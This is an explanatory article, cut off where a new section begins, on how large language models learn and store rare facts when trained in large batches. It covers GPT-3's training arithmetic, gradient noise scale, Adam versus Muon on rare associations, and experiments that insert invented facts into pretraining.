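# How large language models learn and store specific facts when trained in large batches

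## Why training in large batches makes factual learning puzzling

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns most of the facts it can state about the world, from the capital of a country to the birthplace of a minor composer, during pretraining. In this long first stage of training, a program runs the network on a vast collection of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The program makes one adjustment per batch, a large amount of mostly unrelated text, rather than one per sentence. It calculates each adjustment to improve the network's predictions on average across the whole batch.

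*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. For most of its training, each batch held 3.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so a sentence stating an obscure fact made up only a few millionths of any batch that contained it. GPT-3 could still answer a large share of trivia questions without consulting a reference work. Researchers have worked out how facts are learned despite being averaged with the rest of the batch, and where the network stores them, mainly by studying other models, because OpenAI has released neither GPT-3's weights nor its exact training data.

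### From text to a change in the weights

Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. In the invented sentence "The lighthouse at Port Arden was first lit in 1874," general familiarity with English makes many of the tokens fairly easy to predict, but not the year. A model that hasn't learned the date can only spread its probability over many plausible years, and most of the loss that could help it learn the date comes from the one or two tokens that make up the year.

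For every weight in the network, the training program can calculate how fast the loss on some text would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Moving all the weights a short distance against the gradient makes the text a little more probable. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, write the basic rule as

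w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, η for the learning rate, which sets how far they move, and g for the mean of the gradients of all the examples in the batch. One such change is a step. Because g is a mean, the contribution of any one sentence shrinks as the batch grows, and how much of it comes through depends on how the other gradients line up.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with Adam, an algorithm that modifies this rule. Adam replaces g with a running average of recent gradients, then divides each weight's average by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight that usually receives tiny gradients can therefore still move a useful distance. With OpenAI's settings, the influence of any one gradient fades quickly, halving about every seven steps in the running average and about every fourteen in the estimate of typical size.

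Large batches are appealing largely because they speed up training. Many processors can compute gradients for different sequences at the same time and then combine them. Li and colleagues describe a tradeoff between this efficiency and the quality of the model, since a larger batch leaves fewer training steps for the same amount of text. Brown and colleagues used the gradient noise scale, which measures how much gradients differ between examples, to help choose GPT-3's batch size. The more the gradients differ, the more it helps to average over many of them.

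### The parts of a transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. For each token position, it passes a vector of 12,288 numbers through a stack of 96 blocks. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each part of a block takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so later blocks can use information from earlier ones.

Each block contains attention heads and an MLP layer. The attention heads, of which GPT-3 has 96 per block, copy information from one token position to another. In the lighthouse sentence, a head might copy information about "Port Arden" to the position where the model must predict the year. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 49,152 intermediate numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to them and maps the result back to 12,288. The expansion and the mapping back each use a grid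 of weights. Together, the two grids hold about 1.2 billion weights per block and 116 billion across all 96 blocks, or two thirds of the whole model. After the last block, a final grid turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

A badly predicted year produces a gradient for weights in all of these parts at once, from the first block to the last.

### GPT-3's settings and the arithmetic of exposures

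Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, packing several short documents into one sequence. The learning rate peaked at 0.00006, then fell gradually to a tenth of that after 260 billion tokens, so the same gradient moved the weights far less near the end of training than near the start. Li and colleagues, who compiled the published schedules of many models, report that the batch size rose linearly from 32,000 tokens to its full value over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens. They note that OpenAI did not state the exact length of the rise for the largest model.

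Training on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million takes about 94,000 steps. If the batch size grew in proportion to the text already processed, the early stage adds roughly 5,000 to 14,000 steps with smaller batches, all within the first 4% of the text, but 94,000 is close enough for most purposes. A full batch holds about 1,560 sequences. A 20-token statement makes up 1% of its sequence and about six millionths of its batch. If two of those tokens spell the year, less than one millionth of the batch bears directly on the date.

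Suppose 100 documents state the fact and training passes through each of them once. The fact appears about once every 940 steps, with roughly three billion tokens of other text in between. Each appearance is an exposure. GPT-3's actual schedule was less even because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better. The last column below shows the same calculation for a fact found only in 100 documents from one source.

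| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training text | Passes through the source | Steps between exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 | 60% | 0.44 | about 2,100 |
| WebText2 (pages collected by following links) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 | about 320 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 | about 490 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 | about 2,200 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 | about 280 |

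A fact found in only one Wikipedia article came up three or four times in the entire run, about 28,000 steps apart. A fact found on only one Common Crawl page had a less than even chance of coming up at all. Brown and colleagues also removed near-duplicate documents, so most repeats of a fact within a single pass came from documents that differed overall, although a sentence copied into otherwise different pages would have passed the filter.

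Despite these low odds, GPT-3 answered many closed-book questions correctly, with no text to search and only its weights to draw on. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% when given the question alone and 71.2% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Leaked test questions do not explain this result, because accuracy with worked examples was 71.3% on the questions that shared no ten-word run with the training text.

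### What needs explaining

One difficulty is explaining how so small a share of a batch has any lasting effect on the model. The other 3.2 million tokens in the batch, which have nothing to do with lighthouses, affect the same weights. Experience with earlier networks gave little reason to expect success. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), an article from the teaching and research group fast.ai, says that an image classifier typically needs many passes over its data before it learns what any particular picture looks like, and describes this slowness as a fundamental constraint of neural networks throughout their history. GPT-3's training made fewer than four passes over even the source it repeated most.

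The effect of one exposure to a fact must also last until the next. For the 100-document fact, the gap is 940 steps of training on other text. Adam's running averages cannot preserve the fact that long, because they lose nearly all trace of a gradient within a hundred steps, so the weights must store it. GPT-3's training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but at OpenAI's settings this removes only about half a percent over 940 steps. The serious threat is interference, in which updates from other text undo or mask what an exposure contributed.

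Even if a batch changes the weights in a lasting way, the model must also be able to use that change. In the forum thread *LLMs, Batches, and Emergent Episodic Memory*, a participant asked whether a model could draw on what the latest batches had changed if each batch continued the texts of the previous one. Someone replied that they doubted it, because ordinary training would not teach the model how to access the changes the previous batch had made to the weights.

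It is also unclear where the model stores the fact. The training rule doesn't assign the lighthouse an address where its record can be looked up, as a database would. The gradient for this fact changes weights throughout the network, and those same weights help predict many other sentences. Yet the model has to predict 1874 when it sees "Port Arden", without changing the dates it predicts for other lighthouses.

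### How many mentions does a fact need?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked on an online forum how many times a fact must appear in GPT-3's training data before the model learns it, such as ten or ten thousand. Kokotajlo had heard that GPT-3 recognised the names of prominent members of one small internet community, and thought it implausible that each name appeared ten thousand times. If each did, by Kokotajlo's rough estimate, the members' names would together make up one in every hundred thousand words of the training text.

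Kokotajlo then ran a quick test, asking GPT-3 who various members of the community were and searching the web for their names. Many had about ten thousand hits. Since the training text covered only a fraction of the web, Kokotajlo guessed that GPT-3 had learned about each person from a hundred or a thousand mentions. Any answer in the right area counted as correct. Another participant then tried an Estonian politician with 33,000 hits, whom GPT-3 misidentified as a software developer. That result suggests that OpenAI's chosen sources contained unusually many mentions of people whom internet users find interesting. If so, the community's names appeared in the training text more often than web hits imply, and GPT-3's learning was less efficient than it looked.

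Another answer cited privacy research that had extracted strings from a language model even though each appeared in only one training document. But the strings often occurred several times within that document, and the method targeted unusual, random-looking sequences more than ordinary facts. A different answer distinguished a model's initial training from its later learning. GPT-3 needed over a thousand times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime, but once trained it could pick up a new text task quickly. Kokotajlo objected to comparing models with people so directly, because someone who remembers a fact after one reading also has years of sight, sound and action to draw on, and a far larger brain. Another suggestion was that the model could turn a single mention into many by generating further training text from it, though this would take more computing.

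Nobody in the discussion could determine the number of exposures because they couldn't search GPT-3's training text. Counting exposures properly requires a model with open training data and a decision about what the model has to do before the fact counts as known.

### Three senses of knowing a fact

The weakest requirement for having learned a fact is being able to reproduce it. For example, given "The lighthouse at Port Arden was first lit in", the model continues with 1874. Researchers call word-for-word reproduction of a whole passage verbatim memorisation, and it may be only a learned string of tokens.

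Answering a question requires more than reproducing the training sentence, because the wording changes. "When did the light at Port Arden enter service?" shares little with that sentence beyond the name. Drawing a consequence requires still more. To say whether a ship passing in 1870 could have steered by the light, the model must combine the date with something it learned elsewhere, and the answer may contain no word of the original. Success at either task shows that the model has generalised the fact. A participant in Kokotajlo's discussion proposed a test of this kind with an imaginary creature. Statements that the creature lives in water would be scattered through the training data, and the test would check whether the model had become more likely to place it in the Pacific, or to deny that it can survive on land.

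A model can improve at one of these abilities while getting worse at the other. Another participant had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, meaning they had continued its training on a small specialised dataset. On one dataset, extra passes seemed to help, but some passages turned out to be in both the training text and the test text. Further training improved the predictions on those passages and made them worse everywhere else. This is one person's experience with one dataset, but it shows how scores on a test that contains training sentences can improve while the model gets worse at everything else.

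Prompt wording also affects whether a model produces a fact it has learned. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly when given only the question and 29.9% when the prompt included worked examples. On WebQuestions, the figures were 14.4% and 41.5%. The examples didn't change the weights, so the weights must already have held much of the information needed for the extra answers. Brown and colleagues suspect that the style of the questions was unfamiliar to the model. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing about the fact in training.

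### Batch sizes since GPT-3

Several of the largest open models now use batches ten to thirty times the size of GPT-3's. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes increasing the batch size from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens of training. At about 4,000 tokens per sequence, the final batch size is 63 million tokens. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI kept the batch size at 67 million tokens throughout training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a batch size of 75.5 million tokens for the smaller Flash model and a maximum of 94.4 million for the larger Pro model.

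| Model | Batch (million tokens) | Training text (trillion tokens) | Steps | Share of a 20-token statement (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 | 0.3 | about 94,000 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 63 | 14.8 | about 235,000 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 67 | 15.5 | about 231,000 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 75.5 | 32 | about 424,000 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | up to 94.4 | 33 | about 350,000 | 0.21 |
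| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 34 | 15.1 | 450,000 | 0.60 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 2.1, later 8.4 | 10.5 | 3,500,000 | 9.5, later 2.4 |

(The approximate step counts divide the training text by the full batch and so leave out the extra small steps at the start of a run.)

The last two rows show that the growth in batch size is a choice. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose models are unrelated to Kimi K2, first planned to use batches of about 67 million tokens (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). It then tested scaled-down versions of that batch on three small models, comparing each with a batch half the size. Halving the batch lowered the final loss on the training text by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out text, two of the models improved slightly, by 1.1% and 0.4%, and the third did 0.1% worse. The team settled on 34 million tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes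 an eight-billion-weight model whose first three million steps used batches smaller than GPT-3's. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) went down to a batch size of one, although engineers had long held that small batches make training unstable. They used a rule for adjusting Adam so that its running average of squared gradients spans a fixed number of tokens instead of a fixed number of steps.

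Factual learning is therefore more puzzling in the largest open models, because each sentence makes up a smaller share of the batch. The effect of spacing between exposures is harder to judge. A fact found in 100 documents would appear about once every 2,300 steps in Kimi K2's training, compared with once every 940 steps in GPT-3's. But Kimi K2's training text is fifty times larger than GPT-3's, so it should also contain more documents about most subjects. If the number of documents grew in proportion, the same fact would appear about every 45 steps.

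Most of these models are mixtures of experts, in which the MLP layer consists of many separate sub-networks and each token passes through only a few. Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384 experts for each token, and its successor, presented in *Kimi K3* (2026), uses 16 of 896. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert in Kimi K2 receives about 1.4 million of the 67 million tokens in a batch, less than half of what each MLP layer in GPT-3 received. The lighthouse sentence's share may therefore be larger within the experts that handle it than it was in GPT-3. The attention heads still receive the entire batch.

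DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 were also trained with versions of Muon instead of Adam for most or all of their weights. Muon is an algorithm that rescales the update to a whole grid of weights together. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found in experiments on two mixture-of-experts models that Muon's results kept improving as the batch grew, while those of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did not. An explanation of factual learning that relies on Adam's weight-by-weight rescaling may need changes to apply to models trained with Muon.

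Models trained in large batches can still answer factual questions. After pretraining its two V4 models, DeepSeek tested them on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions with definite answers. Flash scored 30.1% and Pro scored 55.2%, although Pro had a larger maximum batch size and trained on almost the same amount of text. Pro also has more than five times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much, if at all, the larger batches lowered its score.

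## What averaging over a batch does to the signal from one fact

Averaging makes a fact's contribution to each step tiny, but it shrinks every other sentence's contribution by the same factor. Whether a larger batch makes a rare fact harder to learn therefore depends less on the fact's share of the batch than on how the learning rate changes with batch size and how the training algorithm turns gradients into weight changes.

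### How one step changes the loss on a fact

The following derivation is original. It assumes plain gradient descent, the basic rule without Adam's modifications. Split a batch into B examples of equal length, such as 20-token pieces, and suppose that one of them gives the date of the Port Arden lighthouse. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on that piece and g_j the gradient for any other piece. One step moves the weights by −η/B times the sum of all B gradients. If the step is small, the loss on the fact changes by the dot product of this movement with g_f (multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results):

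change in the loss on the fact ≈ −(η/B) · |g_f|² − (η/B) · Σ (g_f · g_j)

The learning term, (η/B) · |g_f|², contains the squared length of the fact's gradient, so it always lowers the loss on the fact. Each of the other B − 1 pieces adds one cross term to the sum, which lowers that loss further if the piece's gradient points partly in the same direction as g_f and raises it if the gradient points partly the opposite way.

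On average, the cross terms reflect what the fact has in common with other text. From sentences about other buildings, the model learns that "was first lit in" leads to a year, which helps with the lighthouse sentence but doesn't help it pick 1874 over other years. If the individual cross terms vary independently around this average with a standard deviation of σ, their sum varies by about (η/B) · σ · √(B − 1). Within a single step, the ratio of the learning term to this variation is |g_f|² / (σ√(B − 1)), so a batch 1,000 times larger makes the ratio about 32 times smaller.

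### The same sum, grouped differently

A single step is the wrong unit for comparison, because one large batch takes the place of many small ones. Suppose that N pieces of text pass between one exposure to the fact and the next. Training takes N/B steps to process them. As long as the gradients change little in the meantime, the weights move in total by

−(η/B) · (sum of all N gradients)

The batch size changes the grouping of the terms in this sum and the factor in front, but not the sum itself. The learning term from one exposure is still (η/B) · |g_f|², and the scatter from the N pieces is (η/B) · σ · √N. Their ratio is |g_f|² / (σ√N), which does not depend on B.

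For the fact that appeared once every 940 steps in GPT-3's training, N is about 150 million pieces and √N is about 12,000. If all the gradients have similar lengths, the learning term exceeds the scatter only when the typical overlap (the cosine of the angle) between the fact's gradient and that of an unrelated piece is below 1/12,000. Whether real gradients overlap so little depends partly on the model's width, but in this approximation it doesn't depend on the batch size.

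Batch size affects how much the model learns from each exposure in absolute terms. Doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate halves the amount by which each exposure lowers the loss on the fact. Doubling the learning rate as well restores the original effect.

An older experiment supports the idea that learning rate (η) and batch size (B) act through their ratio. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) describe a "temperature" of training, which is roughly η/B for plain gradient descent with small batches. Partway through training, they cut this ratio to a sixteenth by lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batch or doing some of both. Each time, a measure of how much gradients differ between examples rose 16-fold, then returned to about its old value when they restored the settings. This happened in an image classifier trained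 with plain gradient descent and in a language model trained with Adam. The Adam result is weaker evidence because the change lasted only 100 to 1,500 steps, and Adam's average of squared gradients needed about 1,000 steps to adjust fully. For much of that time, Adam may have acted like plain gradient descent with a fixed rescaling.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The program computes every gradient in a batch at the same weights. If two copies of the lighthouse sentence fall into one batch, their gradients are equally large, whereas in separate steps the second copy's gradient would be smaller because the first had already lowered the loss. A rare fact seldom appears twice in one batch. If 100 exposures fall at random among GPT-3's 94,000 steps, the chance that any two share a batch is about 5%.

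Common patterns occur thousands of times in every batch. Their gradients point in the same direction, and a step that is too long overshoots. The first-order formula leaves this out because it applies only to steps short enough for the loss to change linearly. Overshooting limits how far an engineer can raise the learning rate to make up for a larger batch, and this limit also affects rare facts because they share that learning rate.

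Adam also changes the calculation, because the typical gradient size it divides by depends on the batch size. When differences between examples dominate the batch's gradient, that typical size falls in proportion to 1/√B. Dividing by it offsets part of the shrinkage from averaging, so the learning term and the scatter both scale as η/√B instead of η/B. Their ratio still doesn't depend on B, but the learning rate only has to grow as √B to keep each exposure equally effective. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam grew with the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, before levelling off.

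Adam can help a rare fact far more if some weights receive almost all of their gradient from it. With GPT-3's settings, a weight that gets a gradient after a long time without one moves by about 0.45 times the learning rate in that step, and by about 5.8 times the learning rate in total before the running averages fade. The size of the gradient cancels out, so averaging over a large batch does not make these movements smaller. But Adam adds a small constant to the divisor (0.00000001 for GPT-3), and a gradient that averaging has divided by 160,000 may be too small for its size to cancel out. Most weights also help to predict a lot of other text, and the gradients from that text then determine the divisor.

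Some other parts of GPT-3's training act once per step on the whole batch. OpenAI clipped the gradients, so whenever the length of a batch's gradient exceeded 1, the program scaled the whole gradient down to length 1. A fact therefore contributed less to the update if very surprising text in the same batch triggered clipping. Weight decay per step is proportional to η, so over a fixed quantity of text its effect scales as η/B, like the learning term. If the learning rate rises only with the square root of the batch size, larger batches mean less decay between exposures. Adam's running averages also cover a fixed number of steps, so they span more text when batches are larger. Marek and colleagues' rule corrects this mismatch.

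η/B is a poor guide to how many facts different models learn, as the GPT-3 family shows. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest, with 125 million weights, had a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and batches of 0.5 million tokens. The largest had a tenth of that learning rate and 6.4 times the batch size, so its η/B was 64 times lower, but it answered far more trivia questions correctly.

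The 64-fold drop isn't a like-for-like measure of learning. Since OpenAI used Adam, η/√B is probably a better guide, and it fell only 25-fold. The learning term also includes |g_f|², which sums contributions from every weight, and the largest model had 1,400 times as many weights as the smallest. When more weights move together, each can move less and still produce the same change in the output, which is one reason engineers lower the learning rate as models grow. A larger model also already predicts most text better, so it may have less to learn from a new sentence.

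### The gradient noise scale and the critical batch size

How far can the batch grow before the learning rate can no longer keep up? McCandlish and colleagues approached this by calculating the learning rate that lowers the average loss most in one step of plain gradient descent. Let G be the mean gradient over all training text, Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients of individual examples, which records how much they vary, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Approximating the loss by a quadratic function gives

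best learning rate = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

Here η_max is the best learning rate for an infinitely large batch, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the gradient noise scale B_noise simplifies to tr(Σ)/|G|². This is the variance of each weight's gradient across examples, summed over all weights and divided by the squared length of the mean gradient.

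When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, its gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. When the batch is much larger than the noise scale, any two batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch mostly wastes computation.

Dividing the best learning rate by B connects this result to single facts:

η/B = η_max / (B + B_noise)

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, the learning rate can rise almost in proportion to batch size, and the model learns about as much from each exposure to a fact as it would with a smaller batch. At the noise scale it learns half as much per exposure, and at ten times the noise scale about one eleventh as much. These figures hold only for plain gradient descent with the best learning rate for the next step.

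The critical batch size is the counterpart of the noise scale for a complete training run. Reaching a given loss takes some minimum number of examples, however many steps are used, and some minimum number of steps, however many examples each step uses. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of each. In eight sets of tasks, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. For a small language model with a pre-transformer architecture, the critical batch size was about 100,000 tokens averaged over training, and the noise scale was about 150,000. Both grew during training, because the mean gradient shrinks as a model improves.

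The agreement has not held up in larger language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two OLMo models, which are open models from the Allen Institute for AI with one and seven billion weights. They started short runs from saved points in the original training, using different batch sizes and multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size changed. They took the critical batch size to be the largest batch whose loss after two billion tokens was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. For both models, it was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. Merrill and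 colleagues point out that the original theory assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and neither assumption holds for a language model trained with Adam.

They recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical batch size grows. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a recent run that used this approach over a wider range, increasing the batch from about 1 million to 25 million tokens in six steps over 2.07 trillion tokens of training. The run used AdamW and again scaled the learning rate by the square root of each batch increase. Those increases alone reduced η/B to about a fifth of its starting value but left η/√B unchanged. Whether the model learned less from late exposures than from early ones therefore depends on which ratio better describes the effect of one exposure under AdamW.

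### Why average loss says little about rare facts

A single critical batch size describes the average over all text, to which a rare fact contributes almost nothing. Suppose GPT-3 had failed to learn the lighthouse's date, raising its loss by 5 on each of two tokens in 100 documents. This would add 1,000 to the total loss over 300 billion tokens, or about three billionths to the average. A model could fail to learn three million such facts before its average loss rose by 0.01, the difference that Merrill and colleagues treated as negligible.

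The noise scale has the same limitation. McCandlish and colleagues warn that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. In an idealised case, a fact makes up a fraction p of all examples and no other example has a gradient in its direction. The mean gradient in that direction is p · g_f and the variance is about p · |g_f|², so the noise scale for this fact is about 1/p, the batch size at which each batch contains one exposure on average. For the 100-document fact, it is three billion tokens, 940 times GPT-3's batch size. Common grammar has a far smaller noise scale. If the rare fact were the only consideration, the learning rate could keep rising with the batch size well beyond the point where it must stop rising for common patterns.

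Merrill and colleagues report one result in which average loss did not track question-answering performance. They trained the smaller OLMo model three times on 608 billion tokens. They measured the loss on the training text and how many bits per byte the model needed to predict the correct answers in popular question sets, where fewer bits are better.

| Run | Batch (million tokens) | Loss on training text | Bits per byte on correct answers |
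|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 4.2 | 2.6057 | 1.0112 |
| Growing batch | 4.2, rising to 16.8 | 2.5891 | 1.0316 |
| Large batch | 16.8 | 2.5962 | 1.0571 |

The small-batch run had the worst loss on the training text but the best predictions of correct answers. After a further 50 billion tokens, during which the learning rate fell to zero, it still predicted the answers best (0.9999, against 1.0076 for the growing batch and 1.0193 for the large one). The large-batch run had four times the batch size but only twice the learning rate, so its η/B was half that of the small-batch run. The result fits the idea that each exposure teaches less when η/B is lower. But it is weak evidence about rare facts, because there was only one run per setting and the question sets mix factual knowledge with common sense and other skills. Researchers have tested the effect of batch size more directly by inserting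 invented facts into training text.

### Adam and rare tokens

Even with an unlimited batch, plain gradient descent learns rare items slowly. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They sorted the target tokens into ten groups by frequency, each making up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

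Kunstner and colleagues tested whether noise from small batches caused the gap between Adam and gradient descent by computing gradients over the entire dataset at every step in several smaller experiments. The gap remained. In one experiment, they changed a set of images of handwritten digits so that half the examples belonged to the ten original classes, with about 5,000 examples each, and the other half to about 10,000 new classes, with five examples each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half with rare classes, while Adam learned both halves. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, did about as well as Adam. This suggests that the direction of Adam's updates accounts for most of the benefit.

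A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each class k has its own weight w_k and makes up a fraction π_k of the data. If the loss for each class is half the square of its weight, then gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w_k after t steps = (1 − ηπ_k)^t · (starting value)

Under gradient descent, w_k shrinks towards zero slowly for rare classes, and raising η to speed this up makes the most frequent class unstable. Sign descent moves every w_k at the same speed because the sign of a gradient doesn't depend on π_k. Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for a classification model when all examples of a class are identical and share no features with other classes. In the limit of very small steps, the loss on class k after time t falls as 1/(π_k t) under gradient descent, so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times longer to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss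 falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency.

They describe this setting as oversimplified and biased towards sign descent, since every class has its own weights. In a language model, each token also has its own weights in the final grid that produces probabilities, so the result applies fairly naturally to rare tokens, but less well to rare facts. The tokens in the year 1874 are common, but their connection to Port Arden is rare, and the model has to store that connection in weights it also uses for other facts.

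### Muon and rare associations

Muon treats a grid of weights as a whole, which matters when facts share weights. In the simplest model of storage, a linear associative memory, a grid W turns a vector v for the question ("Port Arden, first lit") into a vector u for the answer ("1874"). Storing the fact means adding to W a multiple of the outer product u vᵀ, a grid whose entries are the products of the entries of u and v. The gradient is a sum of such grids, each weighted by the fact's frequency and by how badly the model predicts the answer. Muon splits the gradient into components in perpendicular directions and gives them all the same strength. If each component corresponds to one fact, the model learns frequent and rare facts at the same speed.

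Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested this on a transformer with 160 million weights. They trained it to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom came up very often and most only rarely. With every algorithm, the model learned the frequent people almost perfectly. Gradient descent did poorly on the rare ones, Adam did better, and Muon did much better than Adam. Most of Muon's advantage remained when they used it only for the MLP layers and for the parts of the attention heads that determine what information to copy. Using it only for the parts that determine where to copy from helped little.

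Wang and colleagues show mathematically that Adam's results can depend on how a model represents its facts. Their analysis assumes that the vectors for different facts are exactly perpendicular, that there are only two levels of frequency and that Adam's running averages are switched off, which reduces Adam to sign descent. When the vectors for different facts have their nonzero entries in different positions, sign descent learns all facts evenly. When those positions overlap, the model can become nearly certain of the best-learned fact while the probability it gives the correct answer for the worst-learned one approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Muon keeps the probabilities of the correct answers for these two facts close together in both cases. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption of perpendicular vectors on 3,000 facts in the open model Llama 3 8B and found average angles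 close to 90 degrees.

In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how training proceeds under similar assumptions, again with perpendicular vectors and gradients taken over the whole dataset. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact of frequency p falls as 1/(pt), the same rate that Kunstner's group derived for classes. Under Muon, the loss on every fact falls exponentially and at nearly the same rate. Li and Wang's group also simulated sign descent on 100 facts in ten frequency groups, and it failed to learn the rare ones. An idealised version performed about as well as Muon, but it required knowing in advance which directions represented which facts. Rescaling each weight separately is therefore enough if the facts line up with individual weights, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they do.

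Perpendicular vectors limit a grid to as many facts as it has dimensions. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, drop this restriction by drawing the vectors at random, so that a grid can hold more facts than dimensions in overlapping directions (superposition). They also include the batch size. Let d be the number of dimensions, and let the frequency of the i-th most common fact be proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, one step from a blank grid stores this many of the most frequent facts:

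gradient descent: the smaller of d^(1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)

Muon: the smaller of d^(1 + 1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)

The limit B^(1/α) arises because rarer facts are unlikely to appear in the batch at all. The other limit comes from interference. Under gradient descent, cross terms from the few most frequent facts drown out a rare fact, and they don't average out in a larger batch. With 1,000 dimensions and α = 1.5, ignoring constant factors, gradient descent stores about 10 facts in one step and stops benefiting from larger batches at around 32 examples. Muon stores about 10,000 facts and keeps benefiting up to around a million examples. In simulations with 100,000 facts, the number stored by gradient descent levelled off soon after the batch reached about 100 examples, while the number stored by Muon kept rising.

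Muon's lead over gradient descent shrinks later in training. To model several steps, Kim and colleagues assume that stored facts contribute nothing to the gradient and all others contribute fully. Gradient descent then needs several steps to store as many facts as there are dimensions, but after that both algorithms advance at the same rate towards the same limit of about d² facts. Over a long run of T steps, they expect the limit set by the batch to become (TB)^(1/α), which depends only on the total number of examples, as in the calculation where batching regroups a sum. But their results compare Muon with plain gradient descent, so they don't show how much GPT-3 lost by using Adam.

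Muon also takes more computation per step. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW in paired runs from the same starting weights, on two language models and two image models. Muon had lower loss in every main comparison after the same amount of data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because the standard implementation of Muon took up more than half of the training time. The equal-data comparison is more relevant to how much a model learns from a fixed number of exposures.

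## Inserting invented facts during pretraining, with large and small batches

Invented facts let researchers measure what a model learns from one exposure, because the model has never seen them before and the researchers know exactly when they appear. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about imaginary people, places and governments into the pretraining text of OLMo models and checked the models' predictions after every step. They then repeated the experiment with batches one sixteenth the size.

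### The invented passages

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a prime minister named Zorgon and a deputy named Calidus. For each passage they prepared 15 test sentences (probes) with the final phrase missing, 1,800 in all. They scored each probe by the log probability the model gives to the missing phrase.

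Five of the 15 probes copy a sentence from the passage and so test verbatim memorisation. Five more reword those sentences but keep the same final phrase. The last five are meant to require combining several statements from the passage and to reuse as little of its wording as possible. Some of these need hardly any combining. For example, a single sentence of the passage answers the question about which technology programme the Martian government launched.

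Chang and colleagues used models with one billion and seven billion weights. They resumed training from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its original run, in this case after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens, slightly more than GPT-3's. An inserted passage took up the front of one sequence, and ordinary text filled the rest.

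Forty passages appeared only once. Another forty appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 steps, or about 420 million tokens. The remaining forty followed the same schedule but were paraphrased anew each time. After these 1,000 steps, training continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone.

### Measuring the gain and what remains of it

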